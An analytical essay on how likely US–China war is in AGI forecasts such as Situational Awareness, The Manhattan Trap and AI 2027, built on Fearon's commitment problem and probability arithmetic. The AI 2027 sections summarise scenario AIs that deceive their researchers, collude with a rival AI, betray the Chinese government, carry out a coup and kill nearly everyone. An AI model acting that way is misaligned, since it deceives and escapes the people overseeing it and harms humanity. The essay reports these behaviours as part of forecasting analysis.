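# Chances of US–China conflict stated or implied in AGI scenarios and strategy papers

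## How a forecast about AI can contain a forecast of war

Since 2024, researchers, former employees of AI companies and security analysts have published a series of scenarios and strategy papers about how the United States and China might behave as artificial intelligence reaches and then passes human ability. Some are stories told month by month, and others are arguments addressed to governments. Most of their authors treat war between the two countries as a real possibility, but few give its probability. Readers often have to infer how likely an author thinks war is, starting from what the author assumes about the technology.

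### The vocabulary of the AI race

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches skilled humans at most cognitive work, but writers disagree about how capable it must be. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the range and skill of a well-educated adult, and tests machines with the test batteries that psychologists use on people. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung set a higher standard in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), where AGI must do most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. They add that a few writers believe AGI has already arrived. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) says AI had not met the educated-adult standard in 2025, because that year's systems combined great knowledge with serious gaps, above all in long-term memory.

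Superintelligence (ASI) is AI that far exceeds humans in all strategically important fields. Takeoff is the period between roughly human-level AI and superintelligence, and it is fast if it lasts months and slow if it lasts many years. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a well-known argument for a fast takeoff. He modeled the growth of a system's intelligence as the effort and skill going into improving it, divided by how hard it is to improve. Once AI does the improving, every advance adds to that effort and skill. Bostrom also expected the difficulty to fall, and concluded that a slow takeoff was possible but less likely. *Superintelligence 6*, a set of reading-group notes on Bostrom's book, calls this one of the book's most controversial arguments and rejects it. Michael Mazarr also rejects it in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (2026). He expects many small steps,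 uneven across fields, with no single threshold.

A lead is the distance between one country's best AI and the other's, usually given in months. Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024), in *The Free World Must Prevail*, says every month of lead matters. Leads can shrink, as many observers concluded in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek appeared to match leading American models at a fraction of the cost. They can also grow, if better AI speeds up work on the next AI. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, an essay from the research organization RAND, examines that possibility.

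A country whose lead keeps growing could eventually gain what Bostrom named a decisive strategic advantage, a position so strong that no rival could prevent its holder from getting its way by force. The country would not have to fight to gain this advantage, and Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) examines whether economic growth alone could be enough. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) doubt that any country could gain such an advantage, since it would need to reduce the harm from a rival's retaliation, including nuclear retaliation, to a level it could accept. But they point out that a government may act on the fear of such an advantage even if it is impossible.

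### Why a state might prefer to fight now

A preventive attack is meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. War destroys things that both sides value, so two governments that agree about who would win should be able to strike a bargain that reflects the likely result and avoid the destruction. The political scientist James Fearon showed in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that they may fail to do so, even when neither misunderstands the other, because of the commitment problem. The bargain has to hold in the future, when one side will be stronger, and no authority above states can enforce what that side promised earlier.

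Fearon's model has two states that divide something worth 1 in every period. The rising state would win a war with probability p₁ today and with a higher probability, p₂, from the next period on. War costs the declining state c. The number δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight that both states give to the next period compared with the present one. The declining state does better by attacking at once when

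δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

The left side measures how far the declining state's military prospects are about to fall, and the right side grows with the cost of fighting. When this condition holds, the rising state could concede everything now in dispute and still not prevent the attack, because both governments know what it will demand later. In Fearon's account, the declining state fears the peace it would have to accept once its rival is stronger, even if it does not expect an invasion.

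Germany faced a version of this problem in 1914. Its leaders watched Russian military power grow and expected a stronger Russia to press harder in the Balkans, threatening the stability of Germany's ally Austria-Hungary. Russia might have promised to hold back, but nobody could have enforced the promise a few years later, when Austria would have had to give way. German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down, but the fear of decline made them readier to risk war. Fearon does not claim that this reasoning alone caused the First World War.

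If the shift in power comes from a decisive strategic advantage instead of the Russian army, p₂ moves close to 1, perhaps within months. Promises also become weaker. Patell and Guest describe two reasons an American government would have difficulty reassuring China. A penalty large enough to make the United States keep a promise today may look trivial compared with what it could gain with overwhelming power, and the officials who made the promise may leave office or change their minds. Powell (2006) found the same mechanism in disputes over things that themselves shift future power. Taiwan is one example, because it produces a large share of the world's advanced chips.

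An argument by the political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, summarized in Matthew Kocher's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, is a serious objection to all this. They observe that large and rapid shifts in power nearly always follow from a decision to build something, and that building takes time. If rivals can see the work, they can threaten to strike before it is finished, and a state that expects the strike will not start. War then requires uncertainty about what the other side is building. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, notes one source of such uncertainty in AI: satellite images can be used to estimate a data center's capacity, but they don't show the algorithms running inside it. The objection is therefore less reassuring for AI than for something easier to observe, such as a fleet of warships.

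Rendall and colleagues give other reasons for doubt. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, an attack might not eliminate the rival's program, and both countries have nuclear weapons, which makes c enormous. They still think a government that could see its rival's AI improving explosively might run the risk, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis.

### What "conflict" can mean

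Writers on AI use the word "conflict" for at least six events, listed here roughly from the least to the most violent.

| Event | What happens | How it relates to the others |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Intruders steal, corrupt or disable a rival's software | Can stay secret and may bring no armed reply |
| Covert sabotage | Agents damage equipment or harm staff | Can stay secret, but a discovered agent may start a crisis |
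| Strike on data centers | Missiles, bombs or drones destroy buildings (a kinetic strike, meaning one by physical force) | The attacker is usually plain, and retaliation is likely |
| Blockade or invasion of Taiwan | China cuts off the island or lands troops | Could happen for reasons unrelated to AI, with or without American intervention |
| Direct US–China war | The two countries' armed forces fight each other | Could begin over Taiwan, over a strike or over something else |
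| Nuclear war | At least one side uses nuclear weapons | Would most likely grow out of a direct war |

The probability of one of these events cannot be used as the probability of another. An author can consistently believe that a serious cyberattack on an American AI company is 90% likely, a direct war 10% likely and a nuclear war 1% likely. If nuclear war can only follow from direct war, its probability is the probability of direct war multiplied by the chance that such a war goes nuclear, so it cannot exceed the probability of direct war. A conflict over Taiwan is harder to place in this sequence, because China could blockade the island while the United States stays out, and the two countries could fight somewhere else.

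The events also differ in how easily a government can deter them. In Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Karl Mueller stresses that everyone would notice a large kinetic strike, whereas the perpetrator of a cyberattack, an act of sabotage or an assassination might remain unknown. A government cannot easily deter attackers by threatening punishment if it may never identify them. A forecaster can therefore expect a great deal of sabotage and very little war without contradiction.

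### Five questions for every document

1. Which event? Numbers drift easily from one event to another. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* contains a probability above 50%, and a hasty reader could take it for the answer to the title. It is in fact the author's chance that a country which alone develops superintelligence goes on to gain a decisive strategic advantage. For war the author gives no number. The essay speaks of a "significant risk" of war in the period before one state develops superintelligence, and the author now thinks a war caused by AI more likely than before.

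2. By what date? A risk of 2% a year comes to about 18% over ten years, since 1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.18. An annual figure and a figure for a decade can express the same belief and look nine times apart.

3. Conditional on what? A conditional probability is the chance of an event given that some other event has happened. Someone who expects war with 30% probability if AGI arrives by 2030, and gives AGI by 2030 a 20% chance, has a 6% chance of AGI by 2030 followed by war (0.3 × 0.2). The chance of war without AGI comes on top of that. Forecasters who estimate the chance of war without assuming that AGI is near produce a baseline forecast, which nobody should set beside the 30% as though it answered the same question. The condition also shifts with the definition, because AGI at the level of an educated adult is likely to come sooner than AGI at the level of the best experts.

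4. Stated or inferred? A stated probability is a number the author gives. An implied probability is one that a reader works out from the author's premises, from the branches of a story or from the results of a game. Judgments in words lie somewhere between. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, call the probability of war "low in absolute terms", which one reader may take as 1% and another as 10%. Patell and Guest place the authors of *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper on deterrence, at the high extreme on preventive conflict, and Burdette and colleagues at the low extreme. That ranks the authors without saying how far apart they are.

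5. Prediction or warning? An author who wants a government to change course describes what will follow if it does not, and may think the change quite likely. The sentence "China would attack" can then be a forecast, an appeal to American leaders or part of a proposed system of threats. Only in the first case is it the author's overall estimate.

### What a story without a number commits its author to

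Suppose an author publishes a story set in 2029. An American company turns its research over to its own AI systems and comes within months of superintelligence. The Chinese government finds out, its agents wreck part of a data center, and both navies go on alert near Taiwan. In the autumn, the two presidents sign a treaty. The author gives no numerical probabilities but claims in the preface that such a race is more likely than not before 2030, that a Chinese government that found out would certainly sabotage the project, and that the most likely outcome is a treaty without a war.

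The first two claims imply that the chance of sabotage is at least the chance of the race, which is over 50%, multiplied by the chance that China finds out, which the author has not given. If a reader puts that second chance at 80%, the chance of sabotage is more than 40%, and if they put it at 50%, it is more than 25%. If the author later tells an interviewer that sabotage before 2030 has a 5% chance, then either the chance that China would find out about a race is less than 10%, or one of the claims in the preface is wrong.

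The preface implies a maximum chance of war but no minimum. According to the preface, a treaty without war is at least as likely as war, and a race cannot end in both, so at most half of such races end in war. If the author puts the chance of a race at 60%, the chance of a war that grows out of it is at most 30%. The preface is also consistent with a belief that only 1% of such races end in war.

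All of these limits come from the preface. Readers can't infer any from the plot, because it is only one of a great many possible paths. If a story has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance once the earlier steps have happened, the whole sequence has about an 11% chance. An author who thinks war is very likely would therefore still give any one detailed route to it a small chance. Authors may also write about a war they think is unlikely, because it is the outcome they think most needs preventing. A story with two endings, one of them a war, isn't a 50% forecast of war either, because the author chose how many endings to write.

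The same caution applies to a tabletop exercise, a game in which people play governments, companies and other actors in an imagined crisis. If war breaks out in three games out of ten, that rate reflects how those players behaved from a starting position the organizers chose. It doesn't account for the chance that the world ever reaches that position, which the organizers may never have estimated.

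## Situational Awareness and the reply that its race would invite war

The best-known argument that the United States must win a race to superintelligence is *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024 by Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. He expected superintelligence by the end of the decade and wrote on the opening page that the country would be in "an all-out race with the CCP" (the Chinese Communist Party) if it was lucky and "an all-out war" if it was not. Six months later, in *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) replied that anyone who accepts his premises should expect the race itself to give China a reason to attack.

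### The argument for racing

Aschenbrenner called it "strikingly plausible" that by 2027 AI models could do the work of an AI researcher. The computing power used for the largest models was growing about threefold a year, and better algorithms were adding a similar gain. By his rough comparison, OpenAI's models had advanced from the level of a preschooler in 2019 to that of a bright high-school student in 2023, and he expected another jump of that size by 2027. Companies could then run hundreds of millions of automated researchers, enough to do a decade of work on algorithms in a year. He forecast a fast takeoff, in which superintelligence would follow soon after the first human-level systems.

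*Situational Awareness* argues that superintelligent researchers could make a century of military progress in less than ten years. Aschenbrenner draws a comparison with the 1991 Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition destroyed more than 3,000 Iraqi tanks and lost 31. He puts the coalition's technological lead at 20 to 30 years. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could create an equally wide gap, and that in a fast takeoff a few months might be enough.

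Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so the comparison is weak evidence about China unless superintelligence can also defeat a nuclear arsenal. Aschenbrenner thought it probably could, because better sensors would find submarines and mobile launchers, swarms of tiny drones would disable them, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile. Patell and Guest are among those who doubt this claim, and the rest of the argument depends heavily on it.

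Aschenbrenner also argued that China could still compete despite American export controls on chips. He pointed out that Huawei already made an AI chip only two to three times worse, per dollar, than Nvidia's equivalent. In ten years China had built roughly as much new electricity capacity as the United States has in total. The main American advantage was in algorithms, and he believed China could steal them because security at the AI companies was so poor. It could even steal a finished model and start its own intelligence explosion.

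*Situational Awareness* concludes that the United States and its allies need a "healthy lead" of about two years. If the lead were only two months, it predicts that the United States would rush to superintelligence without stopping for safety, while both countries developed weapons that kept upsetting the military balance. With a two-year lead, the United States could pause for six months if its AI systems looked hard to control. The paper calls a treaty to slow down "fanciful" in a close race, because a country that secretly broke it and got a few months ahead might win everything.

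### What "lucky" and "unlucky" imply about war

Neither the introduction nor the chapter on China gives a numerical probability of war, so readers can only infer one from the wording. Besides the sentence about luck, *Situational Awareness* describes "a real chance" that the last stage of the race takes place during a world war. *IV. The Project*, the chapter on a future government AGI program, contains the aside "Even if we're lucky enough to not be in a major war".

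People rarely call themselves lucky to have escaped a 2% risk, so the wording rules out a very small number. It also fits badly with a number well above 50%, because someone who thought war was the most likely outcome would probably have said so, and most of Aschenbrenner's recommendations are useful only if there is time to carry them out in peace. A fair reading is somewhere between 10% and 50%. This range rests only on the ordinary meaning of the words, and a reader could still argue for 5% or 60%.

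The range covers more than a war over AI. Aschenbrenner listed several dangers unrelated to AI, including Russia's war in Eastern Europe and China's claim to Taiwan. He noted that some observers expected China to be ready to invade the island by 2027, the year he thought AGI plausible. A war over Taiwan that began for reasons other than AI would therefore count as his unlucky case if it overlapped with the race. The chance that AI itself causes a war must be lower, but he does not say how much lower.

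Aschenbrenner says his main claim is a prediction that governments will take over the development of superintelligence, whether anyone likes it or not. *Against Aschenbrenner* disputes this and argues that his national-security framing helps create the dangerous world he describes. If that is right, the chance of war depends partly on how many officials he persuades.

Aschenbrenner does not appear to have published a newer estimate of the risk of war, and his latest forecasts are about timing. In a letter of November 24, 2026 to investors in the hedge fund he now runs, he predicted full superintelligence in 2028, according to *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’* (Dina, 2026). He expects 2027 alone to bring two to six years of progress at the 2024 pace, with a middle estimate of about three years, according to *爆仓的“AI股神”写了一封167页的长信* (晓静, 2026). If his 2024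 argument is right, this timeline is worrying because it brings the dangerous period closer and makes each month of lead more valuable.

### Why China might attack before the race is over

Katzke and Futerman assume that superintelligence would be decisive and that governments are rational, well informed and concerned above all with their own survival. They then ask what a race would look like under those assumptions. They were responding both to Situational Awareness and to a commission that advises the US Congress on China, which in November 2024 had recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first.

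A nuclear power is safe because it can credibly threaten to retaliate. If an American superintelligence could disarm China, China would lose that safety, and any means of resisting, once the American project succeeded. In this extreme form of the commitment problem, China would have to act before then, while data centers and chip factories were still vulnerable.

Katzke and Futerman accept that an all-out nuclear exchange would be as bad for China as an American superintelligence, but they think China might bet on a limited attack. It could use cyberattacks, conventional weapons or even small nuclear weapons against a few sites, destroying just enough to remove the American lead. The United States would also want to avoid nuclear war, so its retaliation would not be certain, whereas an American superintelligence would end China's security permanently. They argue that having a non-nuclear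 option may make China more likely to strike, because it could hope for a milder response. They also cite a war game in which countries that had fallen behind regularly turned to force.

They add that American advocates have given China good reason to worry. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, had written that democracies should use AI to gain "robust military superiority", which a Chinese planner could take as a clear statement of American intentions.

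Like Aschenbrenner, they give no number. They write of a "significant risk" of great-power war, which rules out little more than a negligible one. They assume a decisive advantage without argument, so their claim is also conditional, and a reader who doubts their assumptions has reason to put the chance of such a war lower.

### Three ways the race might stay peaceful

According to Katzke and Futerman, a race avoids a significant risk of war only if China does not understand what superintelligence would mean, if the United States can hide how close it is, or if China thinks it can win. They argue against all three possibilities, but some of their reasons are better than others.

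Katzke and Futerman reply that if China does not understand what is at stake, the United States has no reason to race, because the case for racing assumes that China is racing too. But a government may race against a rival that it expects to recognize the stakes later, and starting before the rival notices would help it build a two-year lead. Aschenbrenner came close to saying this in Patel's interview *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, published with his essays, when he said he would not want to "wake up the CCP more". China's lack of understanding won't last, however. Aschenbrenner himself expects soaring AI revenue and the automation of programming to alert Beijing, and China would almost certainly notice an American program on the scale of the Manhattan Project.

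The evidence from late 2026 is mixed. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that the Communist Party's theory journal *Qiushi* warned in November of an "intelligence explosion" in which AI might threaten human survival. Chinese AI companies were openly discussing AI that improves itself, though jacquesthibs has the impression that they have begun to take only AGI seriously, not superintelligence. The *Qiushi* warning is also about AI whose goals diverge from human ones, which a government can fear without believing that an American system is about to disarm it. Only the fear of being disarmed supplies a motive for attack. China may therefore be less aware for now than the argument for a Chinese attack requires, though that can't be relied on for long.

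**The United States hides its progress.** Katzke and Futerman consider this unlikely because China could monitor electricity use, construction, supply chains and the movements of researchers, and because even the Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union. They are right that the project itself would be hard to hide, but China would also need to know how far along it is. In Aschenbrenner's scenario, the decisive jump comes from better algorithms, which can't be detected by satellite, so the United States might still conceal the timing for some months.

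That would not reliably prevent war. A Chinese government that knew about the project but not its progress could strike too late, or a year early on a false alarm. Debs and Monteiro's account of preventive war requires this kind of uncertainty. Partial secrecy also weakens Katzke and Futerman's proposal, a treaty against superintelligence that each side checks partly by watching the other's data centers. They acknowledge in a footnote that more efficient algorithms, or training spread over many sites, would make such a treaty harder to enforce.

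China has less reason to risk a war if it thinks it has a good chance of winning the race. Katzke and Futerman object that this requires a very close race, in which both countries put everything into speed and leave no margin for safety. Aschenbrenner largely agrees, since he regards a close race as the most dangerous case. But China only has to believe it can win, so it could overestimate its own program and stay calm while years behind. It could also rely on stealing American work, but Aschenbrenner wants to lock down the American companies, which would take away China's easiest way of keeping up. Katzke and Futerman describe a dilemma in which the American lead disappears if espionage works, and the American project may provoke an attack if espionage fails.

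The list of three also omits a fourth way for the race to stay peaceful, ordinary deterrence, which Aschenbrenner relies on. China might understand the danger, see it coming and expect to lose the race, and still not attack because it doubts that a strike would stop the project or fears the response too much. Katzke and Futerman discuss the fear of retaliation but say only that it might not be enough.

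### What a large lead can do

Aschenbrenner had conceded much of this before the reply appeared. In a note to *Situational Awareness*, he expects a "big incentive" to disable an enemy's computing clusters before the enemy gains a permanent lead. In the interview with Patel, he said the worst moment would come when the United States had a superintelligence in a data center but had not yet built the robots and weapons that would make it safe. China would then know that a single successful strike could save its position. He said the United States would have to protect the data center by threatening nuclear retaliation, as Eisenhower and Kennedy had threatened nuclear war over West Berlin, and he called this "a terrible option".

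The threat is most credible against a missile attack. Patel asked why China would not invade Taiwan or blow up a data center in Arizona, and Aschenbrenner admitted that China might be able to blow up the data center without anyone being able to prove who did it. Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iran's nuclear program, came up as an example. He added that the United States should be preparing something similar to use against the Chinese project. The race he describes therefore includes sabotage by both sides even when it does not end in war.

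A larger US lead helps with safety and avoids a contest in which both countries have new weapons every few weeks, but it does not end this dangerous period. It also removes one of China's reasons not to attack, because China would see that it cannot win by speeding up its own AI development. For a lead to prevent war, the United States must get through the months when its data centers are vulnerable to attack, or China must prefer what the United States offers to the gamble of attacking.

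Aschenbrenner proposes that the United States offer China a deal once both governments can see that the democracies will win. The United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the benefits of superintelligence. China would keep an agreed proportion of the world's computing power, and both sides' AI systems would help enforce the deal. He compares this to Atoms for Peace, the 1950s American program that shared civilian nuclear technology. He argues that China would accept because it would know it had lost, and that the United States would make the offer because it feared a desperate last attack by China.

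Fearon's commitment problem applies to this bargain. If China's share of computing power is small, only an American promise protects it once the United States has overwhelming power. If the share is large enough for China to defend itself, the promise matters less, but the United States has given up its decisive advantage. An arrangement in between might exist, but the United States would have to offer it early, while China could still build up its own protection, whereas Aschenbrenner wants to wait until victory is clear.

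### How much risk of war would make racing a mistake

The two sides disagree most about what happens if the United States holds back. Katzke and Futerman describe the choice as a trust dilemma, where each country prefers restraint as long as it expects the other to do the same. In their illustrative figures, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A country that thinks its rival will hold back with probability p can expect 10p from restraint and 2p + (1 − p) from racing, so restraint is better whenever p exceeds 1/9, or about 11%. With a threshold that low, even very imperfect verification could be enough to make restraint the better choice.

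The result depends on winning alone being worth only 2. Katzke and Futerman set the value that low because they believe the winner would probably face a war, lose control of its AI or lose its democracy to whoever commands the system. Aschenbrenner believes that a country with a healthy lead could avoid most of these dangers. If winning alone were worth 12, each country would race even if it were certain that the other would not. The trust dilemma would then become a prisoner's dilemma, which Katzke and Futerman say the race is not.

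Another of Katzke and Futerman's examples can be extended to give a threshold for war. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20% chance that China will build one if it does not. It considers both outcomes equally disastrous. They grant that a state concerned only with survival would then race, but they leave war out of the example. Let w be the chance that racing leads to an equally disastrous war. The total risk of racing is then w + 0.1(1 − w), which exceeds 20% once w is above 11%. The match with the earlier figure is a coincidence. Much of the range that Aschenbrenner's wording supports lies above this threshold, although his range includes wars that would happen without a race.

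Aschenbrenner would reject the 20%, however. He told readers to assume an all-out Chinese effort and believed that no treaty would hold. If China has a 60% chance of building superintelligence after the United States stops, racing remains the better choice unless the risk of war exceeds about 56%. Someone who shares his view of China can therefore think war quite likely and still favor racing.

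## AI 2027: war, a deal or surrender

Aschenbrenner and his critics argued about the race in general terms. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), published in April 2025, describes it as a month-by-month story, with figures for each side's computing power and the size of the American lead. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote it with Eli Lifland, a top competitive forecaster; Thomas Larsen, who founded an AI policy organization; and Romeo Dean, then a student at Harvard. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it more readable. The scenario draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

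AI 2027 presents its story as a best guess that aims for accuracy. It does not recommend the actions that the governments in it take. A note added in November 2025 explains that 2027 had been the authors' single most likely year for AGI, and that their median estimates were somewhat later.

### The story up to October 2027

In mid-2026 DeepCent, the leading Chinese company in the story, is about six months behind OpenBrain, the leading American one. American export controls have left China with about 12% of the world's computing power for AI, and its own chips are about three years behind the best. The General Secretary of the Communist Party, who had distrusted software companies, decides to nationalize AI research. China's best researchers gradually merge into one group around DeepCent, and more than 80% of China's new chips go to a giant data center at the Tianwan nuclear power plant.

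Some Chinese Communist Party members discuss a blockade or invasion of Taiwan to take away the West's advantage in chips, but the leadership relies on espionage. Its spies think they can steal the weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI) of an American model, but perhaps only once, because OpenBrain would notice and tighten its security. They have to choose between taking the current model and waiting for a better one.

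In early 2027, China steals Agent-2, the best American model, which has tripled the speed of OpenBrain's research on algorithms. The theft shrinks the American lead. When the US government finds out, it becomes more involved in OpenBrain and retaliates with cyberattacks that do little damage. Both countries reposition military forces around Taiwan.

By October OpenBrain has a much stronger model, Agent-4, and some of its researchers have evidence that Agent-4 is deceiving them. DeepCent is two months behind. A committee of company executives and government officials has to decide whether to stop using the model. Those who want to continue argue that a slowdown would give up the lead unless the United States sabotaged the Chinese project, which would probably require kinetic strikes, or signed a last-minute treaty. AI 2027 calls both options "extreme and unlikely", but in a summary of one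 side's case, so this is not necessarily the scenario's own forecast. It also concerns an American strike on China and gives no indication of how likely China is to strike first. The committee votes 6–4, and the scenario has a different ending for each outcome of the vote.

### Two endings without a war

There is no war between the United States and China in either ending.

In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the committee keeps Agent-4 running. By November 2027 DeepCent is three months behind. The General Secretary understands that the United States could soon use AI to bring down his government, and Chinese researchers have convinced him that the technology may escape human control. He offers large concessions for a treaty to pause AI development. OpenBrain's leaders ask the President why the country should stop when it is winning, and the race continues.

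During 2028, AI advisers on both sides persuade the generals that the other country is building terrifying weapons. Both countries build robot factories, swarms of drones and new missiles. In 2029, they sign a treaty to end the buildup, and both replace their AIs with a jointly designed successor. The American and Chinese AIs had arranged all this for their own purposes, because they did not want to fight each other. In 2030, the successor kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

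Katzke and Futerman expect an attack from a country in China's position in November 2027. Its leaders know what superintelligence would mean, they are losing, and the United States has just turned down their offer. AI 2027 does not explain why China holds back during the weeks or months before early 2028. From then on, the explanation is that the Chinese AI has agreed to work with the American one against the humans and has little reason to recommend a war.

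In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and trains a weaker model whose reasoning people can read. The United States loses its lead as a result, and by December 2027 the two countries are level. But the President has merged the computing power of the other American companies into OpenBrain, which now has five times as much as DeepCent. China fears falling permanently behind, so it wants both sides to slow down and is considering war if the United States refuses. "They were prepping to invade Taiwan anyway," *AI 2027* adds. A footnote to this passage refers readers to *Superintelligence Strategy*, which argues that the logic of nuclear deterrence partly applies to AGI.

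Diplomats discuss going to war, pausing, merging the two projects and creating an international regulator. The two governments choose none of these, since each doubts it could verify the other's honesty and neither wants to look weak. Meanwhile they hack each other. American cyberattacks, together with the precautions DeepCent takes against them, slow the Chinese project by about 25% in December and by 40% in February 2028. A forecaster who counted cyberattacks as conflict would have to count this ending, even though the armed forces never fight.

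In February OpenBrain's AI gives the President three options: hold American AI back and let China overtake it, race until the United States can crush China, or make a deal. The AI warns that racing could lead to war, possibly nuclear war, and that China is already making vague threats. The President chooses to race, reasoning that China may not fight and that "a deal can probably be made before it goes nuclear". In the story the gamble succeeds. By July both countries have superintelligence, and the two AIs negotiate a treaty that their governments accept.

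The treaty works because the AIs design a new AI whose first duty is to uphold it, and chips that can run only that AI. Both countries then replace their old chips at the same pace. If one of them backs out when the replacement is 30% complete, it has to fight the 30% of its own infrastructure that runs the treaty AI as well as all of its rival's. This would solve Fearon's commitment problem, since the AI would be the enforcer that states otherwise lack. But the method is impossible today, and AI 2027 expects it to become available only after people have learned to control superintelligence, which is too late to help during the months when China is weighing an attack.

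A second difficulty with this peaceful ending is that the treaty is a decoy. China's AI has secretly betrayed its government, and around 2030 the two AIs carry out a bloodless coup in China that they have planned for years. Most of the world then joins a federation that the United States plainly controls. The Chinese government loses everything it had considered fighting for, so a leader who foresaw this in 2028 would have had at least as much reason to attack as in December 2027. Peace depends on China's AI completely fooling the country's leaders, which a forecaster could easily doubt.

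### What "war, a deal, or effective surrender" leaves open

AI 2027 draws the general lesson from its story that "the race to ASI will end in war, a deal, or effective surrender". It argues that, by default, the leading country gains a decisive advantage. The other countries see this coming and push for an agreement to prevent it. If they do not get one, they "may go to war" rather than submit.

AI 2027 lists these outcomes without giving their probabilities. The chance of war is (1 − d) × f, where d is the chance that the race ends in a deal and f is the chance that the country falling behind fights if there is no deal. The claim fits all of the following beliefs equally well.

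| Chance of a deal (d) | Chance of fighting if there is no deal (f) | War | Surrender |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 2% | 18% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| 20% | 75% | 60% | 20% |

Giving war, a deal and surrender a one-third chance each would make the estimates depend entirely on how AI 2027 words its list. If it had listed conventional war and nuclear war separately, the same reasoning would give war a one-half chance.

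There is a little evidence about d. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that in July 2026 the authors called for a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China. They would have less reason to campaign for a deal if they thought one was nearly certain anyway. This is evidence against a d of 95%, but it is consistent with 70% or 20%. The only evidence about f is the word "may".

The three outcomes also overlap. A war can end in a deal, and both endings of AI 2027 include a signed treaty. But the treaty amounts to a Chinese surrender in the slowdown ending, and both governments lose to their AIs in the race ending. The two endings could therefore be counted as two deals, two surrenders or one of each, depending on whether they are classified by the treaty or its consequences.

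The claim also assumes a race to superintelligence in which the leader gains a decisive advantage. Someone who thinks, like Patell and Guest, that such an advantage is probably out of reach would add a fourth outcome, in which nobody wins the race and nobody has to fight or submit. The chance of war by a certain date also depends on whether the race has reached its final stage by then. AI 2027 says events in 2027 could plausibly go up to about five times faster or slower than it describes, which makes a large difference to any forecast for the next few years.

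### How much risk a peaceful story can contain

Neither ending of AI 2027 includes a war, but this does not imply that its authors think war unlikely. They wrote the story by repeatedly asking what would happen next, and for the race ending they chose what seemed most plausible. A war would appear in such a story only if, at some moment, it was more plausible than every alternative.

The race ending of AI 2027 includes at least four moments when a war could have started: the discussion of Taiwan in 2026, the aftermath of the theft, the rejection of China's offer in November 2027, and the arms buildup of 2028. Suppose the chance of war was 20% at each one, provided that war had not already begun. A scenario that follows the most likely outcome at each step would show no war, even though the chance of war at some point would be 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 59%. A 2% chance each time would produce the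 same story, but the total chance of war would be about 8%.

The slowdown ending adds very little evidence about the chance of war. It shares everything up to October 2027 with the race ending, so it is not an independent forecast. The authors wrote it second, to show a more hopeful outcome, and looked for the most likely route to humans staying in control. A great-power war in 2028 would have made that route harder to describe, so they may have selected for peace as a side effect.

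AI 2027 describes its forecast through the end of 2026 as much better grounded than the rest. It compares forecasting events from October 2027 on to predicting the moves of a much stronger chess player. Almost every moment when the United States and China come close to war falls in the part of the scenario it presents as least certain.

AI 2027 is compatible with an overall chance of war anywhere from about 5% to more than 50%. It probably treats war as less likely than peace at each single step of the race ending. But it also includes talk of war or invasion in Chinese deliberations in both 2026 and 2027, and has an AI adviser warn the President of nuclear war, which would be odd if the danger were meant to be negligible.

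### Alexander on the months before superintelligence

Alexander explains the danger more directly in *My Takeaways From AI 2027* (2025), an essay that gives his own views rather than the team's. He begins with nuclear weapons, arguing that a country that has them and will use them wins every conflict with a country that doesn't. If Russia hears that the United States will have them next year, it can give in or try something desperate to destroy the American program. If the United States already has them and hears that Russia will have them next year, it can attack now or accept a cold war. The mathematician John von Neumann wanted to attack in 1947. Alexander calls the logic sound, though he thinks only a psychopath would have acted on it.

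Alexander expects superintelligence to give its owner the same kind of advantage. The leader might be able to bring down a rival government without bloodshed, so even people who would never start a nuclear war might be tempted to use it. The country in second place therefore has a strong incentive to disrupt the race before that happens. If everyone understands this in advance and the United States is three months ahead, there may be a period in which China decides whether to "lie down and die" or do something dramatic, perhaps launch kinetic strikes on American data centers. In the best case, the two governments use this period to reach a deal. Alexander leaves readers to judge how likely that is.

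The history he relies on only partly supports his argument. The United States was the only nuclear power for four years, until the Soviet test of 1949, and it let the monopoly end without attacking, despite a real incentive to attack. That is only one case, though, and two things have changed since. China could hit data centers, whereas the Soviet Union had no practical way to destroy the American nuclear program, which makes an attack more likely now. But China could also answer an American attack with nuclear weapons, as the Soviet Union could not at the time, which makes an attack less likely. The comparison shows why a government might consider an attack, but it is poor evidence for how often one would go through with it.

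The three-month lead in Alexander's essay is the same as the lead in the race ending when China offers its concessions. The essay treats that moment as a choice between a desperate attack, submission and perhaps a deal. In the race ending, the Chinese government asks for a deal, fails to get it, and then builds its own weapons. This fourth option matters for any estimate of the chance of conflict, because a country that thinks it can still catch up does not yet have to choose between war and surrender.

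### Numbers from the authors and from forecasters

Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen do not appear to have given a probability of US–China war in interviews or comments in 2025. Their estimates of the chance that AI will take over or destroy humanity are easier to find. One common summary puts the figures of people like Kokotajlo and Alexander between 20% and 70%.

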